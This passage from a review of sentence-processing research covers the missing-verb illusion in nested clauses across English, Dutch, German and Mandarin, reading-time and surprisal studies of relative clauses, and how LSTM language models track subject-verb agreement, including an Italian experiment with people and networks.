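In Dutch, every omission lowered the ratings significantly. In English, leaving out the middle verb phrase raised them, and the other omissions made no significant difference. When Frank and Ernst gave both sets of sentences to one group of Dutch speakers, the same people showed the effect in English but not in Dutch.

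English speakers rate the incomplete sentence slightly higher than the complete one, perhaps because only some readers overlook the missing verb on any given occasion. Researchers often call this effect an illusion of grammaticality, but the term is a little strong here because all the average acceptability ratings are below 3 on a 7-point scale.

The comparison suggests that the limit is not simply a number of open dependencies. In both languages, the sentences have three subjects that still need verbs, and the readers are the same people with the same memory. If three open dependencies were too many, those readers should have lost track in Dutch as well. The results in English show only that, by the end of a sentence of depth 2, many readers no longer expect all the verbs it needs.

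It is less certain why Dutch speakers behave like native speakers when they read English. They may have learned what to expect from English sentences, or reading a foreign language may leave them less memory to spare. Frank, Ernst and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these possibilities in *The missing-VP effect in readers of English as a second language* by tracking the eye movements of 58 English and 124 Dutch speakers as they read English. The researchers expected exposure to English to explain the size of the effect, but found only weak evidence for that. They found more support for the explanation that reading a second language is difficult, and concluded that both memory and knowledge of the language play a part.

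A 2012 experiment by De Vries and colleagues is consistent with the reading times in English. German speakers showed a version of the effect when they learned nested patterns in artificial sequences, so their skill with German verbs does not seem to carry over to other material.

Frank and colleagues had suggested a simpler account in 2016 that did not involve memory. Runs of three verb phrases are much more common in Dutch and German than in English, so Dutch and German readers find them less surprising. But if English readers merely disliked three verb phrases in a row, removing any one of them should improve a sentence's rating. In the English ratings that Gibson and Thomas and later Frank and Ernst collected, removing the innermost or the main one did not significantly improve the rating.

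### Attaching a verb to the wrong clause

Häussler and Bader (2015), in *An interference account of the missing-VP effect*, argue that readers keep a place open for each of the three verbs, rather than forgetting one, but put a verb in the wrong place. "Had hired" causes little trouble, because the reader has only just met "the clinic". For the next verb, the reader has to return to one of two interrupted clauses, one about the nurse and one about the patient. The two places are similar, so the reader sometimes puts the verb in the patient's clause. People also tend to remember the first item in a series better than the middle ones, which makes this mistake more likely.

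The same mistake has different consequences in the two versions. In the complete sentence, the reader takes "admitted" as the patient's verb, which leaves "met" without an obvious subject, so the reader notices that something is wrong. In the incomplete sentence, the reader takes "met" as the patient's verb and reaches the end without noticing that the nurse has no verb.

This kind of confusion can occur only when there are two places to mix up. The missing verb for "the nurse" is much easier to notice in "Jack met the patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired", where the main clause is complete before the relative clauses begin. Häussler and Bader make this point by rearranging the manuscript sentence in a similar way. The account also fits the trouble Larkin and Burns's students had with the middle pairs.

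Unlike Vasishth and colleagues, Häussler and Bader found signs of the effect in German. In one of Häussler and Bader's judgement tasks, according to Frank and Ernst, people accepted 81% of complete sentences and 33% of those without the middle verb. Häussler and Bader consider it telling that people accepted so many ungrammatical sentences. Frank and Ernst reply that English and French speakers rate the incomplete version at least as highly as the complete one, and German speakers plainly did not. They disagree partly about what counts as the effect. The 33% acceptance rate shows that German readers can fail to notice a missing middle verb, but they do so much less often than English and French readers.

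The reading times are harder to dismiss. When the whole structure followed an opening like "I believe that", German readers read the complete version more slowly than the one missing a verb, as English readers do. Experience with verbs at the end of clauses does not explain this well, because after "that" even the outermost clause puts its verb at the end. That experience should have helped at least as much as it does without the opening.

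*When missing NPs make double center-embedding sentences acceptable* (Huang and Phillips, 2021) summarises an explanation that Bader offered in 2016. A German main clause has its verb in second position, while a relative clause has it at the end, so readers can tell apart the two places where they still expect a verb. In English the two places are alike. They are also alike in German after an opening like "I believe that", because all three of the clauses that follow end in their verbs. Dutch has the same word order as German in this respect. The explanation depends on how alike the places are and not on who is reading, so it can also explain why Dutch speakers notice the missing verb in Dutch but not in English.

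### A missing noun in Mandarin

Mandarin allows a test in which nouns and verbs swap roles. A Mandarin relative clause comes before the noun it modifies and ends with the marker *de*. The sentence "The police arrested the grandpa who consoled the grandma who sold the house" runs, word for word, "police arrested consoled sold house *de* grandma *de* grandpa". Readers see all three verbs before any of their objects.

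Huang and Phillips removed the last *de* and the noun after it ("grandpa" in this example). People rated the resulting ungrammatical sentences slightly higher than complete ones, though Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Grammaticality illusion or ambiguous interpretation?* that the difference was not statistically significant. This still counts as a missing-noun effect, because the ungrammatical sentences should have scored lower.

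Explanations based on experience do not easily account for this result. Mandarin relative clauses always come before the noun they modify, so Mandarin readers should be as practised at waiting for nouns as German readers are at waiting for verbs. When Huang and Phillips extended a computer model of the experience account to Mandarin, it predicted no effect.

In the incomplete English sentence about Jack, every noun and verb still has a partner, since the clinic hired the nurse and the patient met Jack. But in the Mandarin sentence, a reader who makes "grandma" the object of "arrested" has nobody left to console or be consoled. Huang and Phillips found that people interpreted the Mandarin sentences in ways that neither forgetting nor interference predicts. They propose that readers first attach a word to the wrong clause, as Häussler and Bader say, and then repair the meaning until every noun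 and verb has some role. If the repair succeeds, the sentence seems complete.

Yang and colleagues reject this analysis and argue that the Mandarin effect comes from ambiguity. Because *de* comes only at the end of a relative clause, readers who reach "consoled" or "sold" can't yet tell that one has begun, and they can interpret the verbs in more than one way. Yang and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity while people read simpler sentences, in which the relative clauses came at the start as part of the subject. When a noun was missing, the recordings showed an N400, which usually reflects difficulty with meaning, but no P600, which usually follows grammatical errors. In a second experiment, the words themselves made the intended interpretation clearer, and the P600 appeared.

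The second experiment is good evidence that ambiguity can keep readers from noticing a missing noun. But Yang and colleagues had to move the relative clauses to the start to make the sentences manageable, so ambiguity may not fully explain the effect in the harder originals. The explanation also does not apply to English, where "who" marks the start of each relative clause. If Yang and colleagues are right, similar effects in the two languages have different causes.

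### Memory that depends on the language

Lossy-context surprisal (see the formula in the section on theories) accounts for both forgetting and experience with a language. Futrell, Gibson and Levy applied it to the missing verb in 2020. German readers have seen many relative clauses that end with a verb, so if they forget some words, they are likely to reconstruct a context that requires three verbs. English readers are more likely to reconstruct a simpler context that requires two. At some rates of forgetting, the model produced the effect in English but not in German.

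This solution is attractive because it explains why memory matters and why languages differ without assuming that their speakers have different memories. It can also explain the Dutch readers' results if they use their knowledge of English to fill in the parts of an English sentence they have forgotten. But Futrell and colleagues tested the model on small artificial grammars, and it has done less well since. When Huang and Phillips extended it to Mandarin, it made the wrong prediction.

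McCurdy, Christian and colleagues (2025), in *Two ways into the hall of mirrors*, tested the version that Hahn and colleagues built for ordinary text. They trained it on English and German and varied the share of words it forgot from 20% to 80%. At the higher rates, it preferred the incomplete sentences in both languages. Forgetting can therefore produce the effect, but in this test it did not produce the difference between English and German that the theory was meant to explain.

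### Neural networks and the missing verb

Researchers can also use language models to separate the effects of memory and experience, since they can choose a network's size and how much text it learns from. Early simulations supported the role of experience, as recurrent networks trained on artificial languages preferred incomplete sentences when the language resembled English and complete ones when it resembled German. Frank and colleagues then trained a single network on real Dutch and English text. It reproduced the direction of the difference between the languages, although McCurdy and colleagues note that its preference in English was not statistically significant.

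*The Missing-VP/NP Illusion Through the Lens of Language Models* (He and Frank, 2026) measured surprisal in English at the word after the last verb ("Jack" in the example). A network shows the effect if "Jack" is more surprising in the complete sentence than in the incomplete one. The first models tested were transformers that others had already trained, including GPT-2 and several multilingual models. They had 117 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). None of the model families showed the effect in English, but they did show it in Mandarin. Larger models did not consistently behave more or less like people.

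He and Frank then trained their own LSTMs, with one or two layers, on 1 million to 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). These small networks showed the effect in English at every amount of training. In Mandarin, the effect grew with training and was stronger in the two-layer networks. In German and Dutch, it moved towards zero as training increased. More training therefore brought the LSTMs closer to human readers in Mandarin, German and Dutch, but not in English.

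McCurdy and colleagues tested other transformers and found that whether the effect appears in English depends on the model. GPT-2's surprisal was higher for the incomplete sentences, in line with He and Frank's result. This difference shrank as models got larger, and the largest models, versions of DeepSeek and LLaMA 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, showed the effect.

| | English | German | Dutch | Mandarin |
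|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | effect | mostly no effect | no effect | effect |
| Small LSTMs (He and Frank) | effect | fades with training | fades with training | grows with training |
| Transformers (He and Frank) | no effect | not tested | not tested | effect |
| Transformers (McCurdy and colleagues) | reversed in GPT-2, effect in the largest | effect in the larger models | no effect | not tested |

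Limited memory could explain why the LSTMs, unlike GPT-2, fail to detect a missing middle verb in English. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that current language models predict upcoming words better than people do because they have more training data and stronger memory. By that reasoning, however, the largest models should detect the missing verb most reliably. McCurdy and colleagues take the result for the largest English models as strong support for the explanation based on experience, since limited memory is an unlikely cause in networks of that size.

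The German models make that conclusion less secure. The larger ones also showed the effect, even though they had been trained on at least 50 billion tokens of German and German readers mostly notice the missing verb. Their developers had started from models already trained on English, so the effect might have carried over from English. But the Dutch models also started from English models, and all of them preferred the complete sentences. Large transformers therefore differ from human readers in which languages they accept a missing verb. These results all measure surprisal at a single word. A later section covers a separate test, in which researchers asked GPT-4 for its judgement.

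## Reading times in sentences with one and two embedded clauses

Reading times can show which words cause difficulty even when no verb is missing. Researchers measure reading times with eye tracking, self-paced reading, and the maze task. In self-paced reading, people press a key to reveal each word. In the maze task, they see two words at each step and choose the one that can continue the sentence.

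Difficulty with one word often slows reading of the next word or two, an effect called spillover. It is strongest in self-paced reading and weakest in the maze task. Because of spillover, researchers can agree that a sentence is hard but disagree about which word makes it hard.

### Where object-extracted clauses slow readers down

In sentences with one embedded clause, English readers find object-extracted relative clauses harder than subject-extracted ones. Gordon and Lowder (2012) divide the explanations into those based on memory, on interpretation and on how often people encounter each kind of clause. The main theories differ on where the difficulty should start in a sentence like "The reporter who the photographer sent to the editor hoped for a story". Dependency locality theory predicts that it starts at "sent", which the reader has to connect to both the photographer and the reporter.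 Surprisal theory predicts that it starts at the "the" before "photographer", because a verb is more common after "who". Under surprisal theory, "sent" should be easy because readers know by then that a verb is coming.

King and Just (1991) and Gordon and colleagues (2001) both found slow reading around the verbs. Grodner and Gibson (2005), in *Consequences of the Serial Nature of Linguistic Input for Sentenial Complexity*, argued that neither experiment could show exactly which word people slowed down on. King and Just's data included a condition in which people had to remember the last words of several sentences while reading. Their analysis also combined the start of the relative clause with the noun before it. Gordon and colleagues showed each word alone in the centre of the screen, and people spent more than 950 milliseconds (ms) on each verb. In both experiments the two verbs were next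 to each other, so a delay at the main verb could have been spillover from the verb before it.

Grodner and Gibson separated the verbs with a phrase like "to the editor". The subject-extracted versions used the same words ("The reporter who sent the photographer to the editor"). Forty-two people read the sentences at their own pace. The table gives the average reading time per word in milliseconds.

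| Relative clause | who | the photographer | sent | to the editor | hoped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-extracted | 343 | 353 | 422 | 398 | 401 |
| Subject-extracted | 350 | 360 | 355 | 356 | 404 |

The extra time begins at "sent", where it is 67 ms, or 19%, continues into the next phrase, and is gone by the main verb. There is none at "the photographer". People answered 85% of the questions correctly after object-extracted clauses and 88% after subject-extracted ones, not a reliable difference. At depth 1, then, object extraction slowed these readers by a fraction of a second and had little or no effect on their comprehension.

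### Eye tracking and the maze task

Staub's (2010) eye-tracking study, *Eye movements and processing difficulty in object relative clauses*, found difficulty at both the noun phrase and the verb of the relative clause. Readers were much more likely to look back from "the senator" in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". They also spent longer on the verb in the first, object-extracted version. Staub concluded that the difficulty at the noun phrase comes from unexpected structure and the difficulty at the verb from retrieving earlier words from memory.

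Later eye-tracking experiments partly support this. *Comprehension and Eye Movements in the Processing of Subject- and Object-Relative Clauses* reports, as Staub did, longer reading times at the verb without a significant increase in looking back. *The Matrix Verb as a Source of Comprehension Difficulty in Object Relative Sentences* (2016) confirms that both the verb and the noun phrase cause difficulty, but finds substantially more at the noun phrase.

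In the maze task, readers slow down only at the start of the noun phrase. McCurdy and Hahn (2024), in *Lossy Context Surprisal Predicts Task-Dependent Patterns in Relative Clause Processing*, cite two maze studies with this result, by Forster and colleagues (2009) and by Vani and colleagues (2021). Vani and colleagues suggested that the delay at the verb in eye tracking might be spillover from the noun phrase. If so, surprisal theory would correctly predict where the difficulty starts, and could explain it without assuming extra demands on memory.

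McCurdy and Hahn propose instead that people remember more of the sentence in the maze task, because they need it to choose the right word. They used lossy-context surprisal, a model in which readers predict each word from a partly forgotten context. When the model kept 60% of the preceding words, it predicted a delay at "the" and none at the verb, as in the maze task. When it kept 20%, it also predicted a delay at the verb. A reader who has forgotten part of "The director that" has less reason to expect a verb after "the dancer".

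McCurdy and Hahn chose these percentages by fitting the model to reading times for other sentences, not for the relative clauses. They also reanalysed eye-tracking data from Roland and colleagues (2021) and found that a delay at the verb remained after they adjusted for spillover, so spillover explains some of the delay but probably not all of it.

Psychologists usually expect a demanding task to leave less memory available, which is a difficulty for this account. McCurdy and Hahn reply that the effort in the maze task goes into following the sentence itself. Their model also predicts a clear delay at "the" at both memory levels, but the delay there in Staub's reading times was small and not significant.

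### When the two nouns differ

How much object extraction slows reading depends on the nouns. Gordon and colleagues (2001) reduced the slowdown by using two different types of noun phrase, such as a description and a name. Traxler and colleagues (2002) reduced it by varying which noun referred to a person and which to a thing. Grodner and Gibson acknowledge that such changes can shrink or even eliminate the slowdown. Every version has one embedded clause and the same links between nouns and verbs, so the number of open dependencies cannot explain the change.

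Interference theory explains it well, because nouns of different kinds are harder to confuse. Experience could also explain it, since English speakers use object-extracted clauses more often about things than about people. The timing helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. *Effects of animacy and noun-phrase relatedness on the processing of complex sentences* (Lowder and Gordon, 2014) compares sentences beginning "The article that the senator" with those beginning "The senator that the article". It reports that the difference in difficulty can begin as early as the second noun, before readers reach a verb. Confusion when retrieving nouns at the verb cannot explain such an early effect, although it may add to the difficulty later.

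Grodner and Gibson accept that the choice of nouns matters but say that it can only mask the effect of distance. But distance does not always slow readers. In experiments on German, Hindi and Japanese, extra words before a verb left its reading time unchanged or shortened it. Grodner and Gibson suggest that these words helped readers predict the verb.

Results from Mandarin Chinese are disputed. A Mandarin relative clause comes before its noun, so the gap in an object-extracted clause is closer to that noun than the gap in a subject-extracted one. If greater distance makes a clause harder to read, object-extracted clauses should be easier in Mandarin, the opposite of English. Hsiao and Gibson reported in 2003 that Mandarin readers found them easier, but some later experiments have found the same and others the reverse.

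### How much of the cost surprisal predicts

If less predictable words take longer to read, a language model's surprisal should predict where readers slow down and by how much. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, tested this with self-paced reading times from 2,000 people. They computed surprisal with an LSTM trained on Wikipedia and with the smallest version of GPT-2. They estimated from ordinary sentences how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then applied the same rate to difficult sentences.

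The largest discrepancy came from garden-path sentences, whose openings mislead readers about their structure. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", readers first take "fed" as the main verb, but the sentence means that somebody fed the lamb to the girl. People spent 202 ms longer on the word after "remained" than they did when the sentence included "who was" before "fed". The models predicted a difference of about 7 ms. With GPT-2, each extra bit of surprisal added only about 1 ms to the reading time of the next word, so a 202 ms delay would require roughly 180 extra bits.

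Both versions of the sentence about the girl have one subject-extracted clause in the middle of another clause. The difference in reading time between them is about three times the object-extraction slowdown that Grodner and Gibson found at "sent". It comes from readers failing to recognise the embedded clause, not from the number of open dependencies.

For three other types of difficult sentence, the models also predicted delays in the right place that were too small. The table includes the sentence about "fed" for comparison:

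| Type of difficulty | Extra reading time | How many times the predicted size |
|---|---|---|
| "Fed" taken as the main verb | 202 ms | about 31 |
| "The lamb" taken as the object of "found" in "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" | 64 ms | about 10 |
| Verb that does not agree with its subject | 57 ms | about 7 |
| Relative clause that belongs to the more distant of two nouns | 27 ms | about 5 |

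The models' predictions for relative clauses were wrong in a different way. Huang and colleagues used Staub's sentences to compare reading times for the same words in subject-extracted clauses and object-extracted clauses, such as "The bus driver that the kids followed". People read "followed" more slowly in object-extracted clauses, but there was no clear difference at "the" or "kids". Both models predicted that "kids" would be read faster in object-extracted clauses.

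Huang and colleagues suspect that this odd prediction comes from the words just before the noun phrase, which necessarily differ between the two kinds of clause. A statistical model with only word length, frequency and position predicted an even larger advantage for object-extracted clauses, so adding surprisal brought the prediction closer to the observed reading times. Huang and colleagues also warn that the delay at "followed" might be spillover from "the kids". The benchmark therefore gives much stronger evidence against surprisal as a full explanation for garden-path sentences than for relative clauses. Readers answered questions about who followed whom slightly more accurately after object-extracted clauses (78%) than after subject-extracted ones (74%).

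Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing in language comprehension*, repeated the experiment with eye tracking. They recorded 368 people and compared their reading times with 407 sets of surprisal estimates from six families of models. When readers moved forward without looking back, they spent 17 ms longer on "the" in object-extracted clauses. Surprisal theory predicts a slowdown at this word, and 17 ms is close to the 14 ms predicted from GPT-2's estimates. An experiment with 40 people could easily miss an effect this small.

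The models underestimated how much more often readers looked back in object-extracted clauses. Readers were 116% more likely to look back from "the", while the models chosen to represent the six families predicted an increase of at most 36%. At the noun, the increase was 154% and the highest prediction was 24%. Timkey and colleagues conclude that predictability controls how fast people read forward, and that looking back reflects separate work on the structure of the sentence.

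This may help explain why the methods disagree about relative clauses. In self-paced reading, the earlier words have disappeared, so a reader who wants to look back from "the kids" can only wait. Some of that waiting may happen one word later, at the verb. It cannot explain all of the slowdown at the verb, because Staub found longer reading times there even when people could look back.

Huang and colleagues tested only two language models but expected stronger ones to do no better, since larger models trained on more text generally fit human reading times less well. Timkey and colleagues likewise found that larger models predicted smaller garden-path effects. However, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that surprisal from a suitable model can explain these effects. The failure of current models therefore does not prove that prediction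 is insufficient, because people may predict words differently from a system trained to predict them as accurately as possible.

### A second clause that costs little

In Grodner and Gibson's other experiment, 49 people read six types of sentence, one of which had two embedded clauses. The types varied in what came between the nouns and their verbs. For each type, the table shows the highest integration cost that dependency locality theory assigns to a verb and the share of questions people answered correctly.

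| Sentence | Depth | Highest cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse supervised the administrator | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| The nurse from the clinic supervised the administrator | 0 | 2 | 91% |
| The nurse who was from the clinic supervised the administrator | 1 | 3 | 89% |
| The administrator who the nurse supervised scolded the medic | 1 | 3 | 78% |
| The administrator who the nurse from the clinic supervised scolded the medic | 1 | 5 | 77% |
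| The administrator who the nurse who was from the clinic supervised scolded the medic | 2 | 7 | 76% |

Comprehension accuracy falls by about 11 percentage points with the object-extracted clause, then hardly changes when "from the clinic" is added, even though the sentence with that phrase has two long-range dependencies open at once, like the Long-Nested sentences. All its nouns are singular, though, so it doesn't test for errors in choosing a singular or plural verb.

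Going from depth 1 to depth 2 also made little difference to accuracy here. The last sentence has the same highest integration cost, 7, as the sentence about the dog, the cat and the mouse. But English readers in Vasishth and colleagues' experiments answered only 54% to 58% of questions correctly after sentences of the latter type. The questions were different, so the size of the gap in accuracy is uncertain, but neither depth nor the highest integration cost explains the gap.

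A better explanation is that the verb in "who was from the clinic" comes immediately after its subject, "who". At most two nouns, the administrator and the nurse, need verbs at the same time, compared with three in the harder type. A clinic is also unlikely to supervise or scold anyone. The comparison is therefore consistent with both a limit on the number of subjects that still need verbs and confusion between similar nouns.

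Reading times still followed integration cost fairly closely. Integration cost accounted for 89% of the variation among the six average times at the first verb, and for 24% when Grodner and Gibson analyzed the sentences individually. They left out trials with wrong answers, so the readers had probably understood the sentences. Distance therefore seems able to slow readers down without preventing them from understanding.

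### "Report" and "fact" at depth 2

Hahn and colleagues tested whether the difficulty of leaving two nested clauses depends on the words in the sentence. They used sentences with one, two or three subject-verb pairs:

| Subject-verb pairs | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The report was surprising |
| 2 | 1 | The report that the doctor annoyed the patient was surprising |
| 3 | 2 | The report that the doctor who the diplomat mistrusted annoyed the patient was surprising |

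The key measurement is how long people take to read "was", where the sentence returns to the main clause. Only the clause about the diplomat is an object-extracted relative clause. The clause around it states what the report said, and people find such clauses easier.

In Hahn and colleagues' version of lossy-context surprisal, a reader who has forgotten "that" is more likely to restore the embedded clause after "the fact" than after "the report", and so more likely to expect "was". Without an embedded clause, the prediction reverses because a reader expects "that" after "The fact", which makes "was" more surprising there than after "The report". The model was trained on ordinary text, without human reading times.

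The advantage of "fact" after an embedded clause disappears if the model retains nearly all of the earlier words, because it then does not have to infer what they were. If it retains very few, sentences with one embedded clause become about as hard as sentences with two.

One hundred English speakers took part in Experiment 1, which used the maze task. Each read only ten test sentences, mixed with thirty others, so that they would not get used to the structure. Experiment 2 repeated the test with 200 people and new sentences, and varied whether the first noun could be the subject of the second-to-last verb. For example, "report" can be the subject of "annoyed" but not of "cured". The table shows the differences in reading time at the last verb.

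| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three subject-verb pairs instead of two | 217 ms slower | 337 ms slower |
| "Fact" instead of "report", no embedded clause | 297 ms slower | 193 ms slower |
| "Fact" instead of "report", one or two embedded clauses | 166 ms faster | 105 ms faster |
| "Annoyed" instead of "cured" | not tested | 96 ms slower |

All four effects are in the direction the model predicted. The estimates for individual words are less precise than those for depth. In Experiment 1, for example, the 95% interval for the advantage of "fact" runs from 41 to 297 ms. But the advantage appeared in both experiments, and Hahn and colleagues found supporting evidence in earlier reading-time studies with 501 people and in two rating studies with 335.

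The effect of "cured" agrees with Larkin and Burns's finding that people pair nouns and verbs better when only one pairing makes sense. It also shows that the benefit extends to the later word "was". Readers reach "was" after "cured the patient", so they must be using the meaning of that phrase to work out whether the sentence still needs a verb.

These results count against the idea that people have a fixed number of storage places. "Report" and "fact" each need one place, and swapping them doesn't change how long any dependency stays open. But using "fact" instead of "report" saved about three quarters as much time as a second embedded clause added in Experiment 1, and about a third as much in Experiment 2. The noun also affected reading times at depth 1, where people are well within any proposed limit. When Hahn and colleagues combined their data, the effects of the noun and of the verb's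 meaning were larger at depth 2 than at depth 1.

Depth, the number of nested clauses, still had a large effect of its own. The results suggest that each additional clause leaves the reader less certain of what came before, and that familiar or informative words restore some of that certainty. The maze task cannot rule out the possibility that words affect reading speed while a fixed limit determines whether people understand the sentence at all. People chose the wrong word at the last verb in only 5.2% of trials (at most about 13% of those at depth 2), but they could reject an unsuitable alternative without knowing who mistrusted whom.

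It is also unclear how much people remember. Hahn and colleagues presented their main predictions for a model that remembers ten words, but McCurdy and Hahn report that a memory of five words best fitted ordinary sentences from the maze task in the same study. For the same sentences in self-paced reading and eye tracking, the best fit was three words, at which the model no longer separates depth 1 from depth 2. People may therefore reconstruct forgotten words, as in the model, but its account of what they forget may be too simple. Hahn and colleagues also tried a model that stored only a compressed gist of the context, but it did not produce the pattern in their data.

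### Completing unfinished sentences

A slow response at "was" shows that the reader was not ready for it, but not what the reader expected instead. In a third experiment, Hahn and colleagues therefore asked 80 English speakers to complete openings like "The report that the doctor who the diplomat". A grammatical ending needs three verbs, as in "mistrusted cured the patient was surprising". Someone who writes only "mistrusted was surprising" has left out the verb that goes with "the doctor", and English readers often do not notice when this verb is missing.

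People left out verbs less often when the first noun was one like "fact". The openings all had the same structure and three subjects that needed verbs, so the difference came from the first noun alone. A linguist counted the verbs without knowing which noun each person had seen.

Sixty Spanish speakers and sixty German speakers showed the same pattern, with effects of similar size. The Spanish openings used a subject-extracted inner clause, as in "the fact that the director who", because object-extracted clauses that begin with their subject sound less natural in Spanish. This means the pattern does not depend on object extraction. The German openings came after phrases like "Klaus said that", which bring the difficulty of nested clauses in German closer to that in English. The overall rate at which people left out a verb differed between languages, but in English, Spanish and German, people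 finished the sentence correctly more often when its noun was one that commonly introduces a clause.

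## Agreement errors when two long dependencies are open at once

In "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", the speaker has made the verb agree with "cabinet" instead of "keys". Psychologists call this mistake an agreement error. They call "cabinet" the attractor and its influence on the verb agreement attraction. In 1991 Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller asked people to complete openings like "The keys to the cabinet" and found more errors when the two nouns differed in number.

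Agreement errors can show whether readers still remember the subject when they reach its verb. After "The keys to the cabinets", a reader who has forgotten "keys" and goes by the last noun will still correctly choose a plural verb. After "The keys to the cabinet", the same reader will wrongly choose a singular one. Since the verb has only two forms, someone who guesses will be right half the time. An error rate well above one half means that the person or network is consistently matching the verb to the wrong noun rather than guessing.

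Number is only a small part of what a reader has to remember. Someone who misses the error of "is" in the sentence about the keys probably still knows that the keys are on the table.

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained neural networks to predict from the words before a verb whether it would be singular or plural. As with people, errors increased when nouns of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Later researchers tested agreement in language models that had learned only to predict the next word. When the subject is plural, a model passes if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

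But people and networks differ in where they make these errors. Bock and Cutting (1992) found that people make more errors when the attractor is in a prepositional phrase, such as "near the cars", than when it is in a relative clause. Linzen and Leonard (2018) repeated that experiment in a form that also suits networks, in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*. Lakretz and colleagues report in their review of capacity limits that recurrent networks show the opposite pattern.

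### How a network carries number over a distance

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how an LSTM stores the subject's number. The network, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word in English Wikipedia, has 1,300 units in two layers. The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and retested the network on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets the guy".

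Only two units had a large effect. The table shows the percentage of correct verb forms, with a dash where removing the unit lowered accuracy by less than 10%.

| Opening | Whole network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

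When the two nouns differed in number, removing unit 988 reduced the network's accuracy to about chance for singular subjects, and removing unit 776 did the same for plural ones. Removing either unit did little harm when the verb came right after the subject or when only an adverb separated them.

An LSTM unit updates its stored value at each word with the help of two gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1:

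new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × candidate value

The candidate value depends on the current word and the network's previous state. If the forget gate is at 1 and the input gate is at 0, the stored value stays the same whatever the next word is. In the number units, the input gate opens at the subject and then stays closed until the verb, while the forget gate stays near 1. These units therefore still store the singular number of "boy" after the network reads "cars".

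Another unit, 1150, appears to control the timing. Its activity rises at the subject, stays high until the verb even when another clause comes in between, and then drops. Its connections to the two number units push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. No other unit affects those gates as strongly.

The network also has short-range units, whose activity depends on whether the last noun was singular or plural. In "The boy near the cars", they represent a singular after "boy" and a plural after "cars". Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of them in the second layer. These units are enough for verb agreement in a sentence like "The boy greets the guy", and removing all ten made the network worse at such sentences.

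The long-range units almost always held the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-range units may have caused those errors by outweighing the long-range units.

### Why a second long link should fail

This circuit can handle two long-range dependencies if one ends before the other begins. In "The boy near the cars says that the farmer near the fathers smiles", the number units are free again after "says", so they can store the number of "farmer".

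In a nested sentence, the second subject arrives before the first has its verb. The long-range units' input gates are then closed, so these units cannot store the second subject's grammatical number. Separate units for singular and plural do not help, because both follow the timing of unit 1150 and each suppresses the other. The long-range units can therefore hold only one subject's number at a time.

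The table shows what should happen in "The boys that the farmer near the fathers watches know the daughters":

| Word just read | Long-range units | Short-range units | Correct next verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| boys | plural | plural | |
| farmer | plural | singular | |
| fathers | plural | plural | watches |
| watches | plural | singular | know |

After "fathers", both sets of units represent a plural, but the next verb must be singular because its subject is "farmer". The network should therefore choose the plural "watch" most of the time, so its accuracy on this verb would be below chance. It should then get the main verb right, because the long-range units still hold the number of "boys".

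Without "near the fathers", the short-range units would still represent the singular "farmer" at the embedded verb. But the long-range units would favour the plural, so the network might predict either form.

The circuit therefore predicts more errors on the shorter of the two dependencies. Only "fathers" separates "farmer" from its verb, whereas a whole clause separates "boys" from the main verb, "know". If difficulty depended only on distance, the main verb would be harder.

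Augmented transition networks, an older method for analysing sentences by computer, had a similar problem. They kept an unfinished dependency in a single store called HOLD, and Lakretz and colleagues point out that it was unclear how to extend that store to several dependencies.

### The Italian experiment

Lakretz and colleagues tested these predictions on a network and on people, using four types of Italian sentence. "Short" and "Long" describe only the length of the embedded dependency.

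| Sentence type | Example in translation | Predicted accuracy on the embedded verb |
|---|---|---|
| Short-Successive | The son says that the boy loves | good |
| Long-Successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | good |
| Short-Nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | no firm prediction |
| Long-Nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | poor |

They chose Italian partly because its verbs make a fairer test. An English plural verb looks the same as the infinitive and most other present-tense forms, so it is much more common in text than the singular. A network could do well on plural verbs without tracking the subject, just by defaulting to the more common form. The available Italian network was also better at nested sentences than the English one.

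The Italian network was also an LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues, with 1,300 units, trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia. Lakretz and colleagues trained 19 more copies on the same text from different random starting values, to check that the circuit was not specific to one training run.

All 20 networks relied on very few units for agreement. When a plural subject was followed by a singular attractor, removing two units on average brought accuracy down to chance, and no network required removing more than three. Removing more units lowered accuracy to about 10%, so the networks defaulted to a singular verb without these units. In 19 of the networks, the most important unit stored the subject's number until the verb, as in English. A similarly small set of units carried grammatical gender from a noun to an adjective.

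For the human experiment, Lakretz and colleagues recruited 61 psychology students in Milan, all native Italian speakers. The students read each sentence one word at a time, with a new word every half second. They pressed a key as soon as they noticed a mistake, and at the end of each sentence they chose "correct" or "incorrect". The screen then showed whether their answer was right.

Each student judged 540 sentences in two sessions of about 45 minutes, and each session began with 40 practice sentences. A third of the test sentences were correct and a third had one verb with the wrong number. The rest were fillers, many of which had a different kind of mistake.

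The researchers counted an error whenever a student failed to notice a verb with the wrong grammatical number. Only one verb in a sentence was wrong, so they could tell whether the error involved the main or the embedded dependency. The network instead had to predict the verb (see the section on whether human and model scores measure the same thing).

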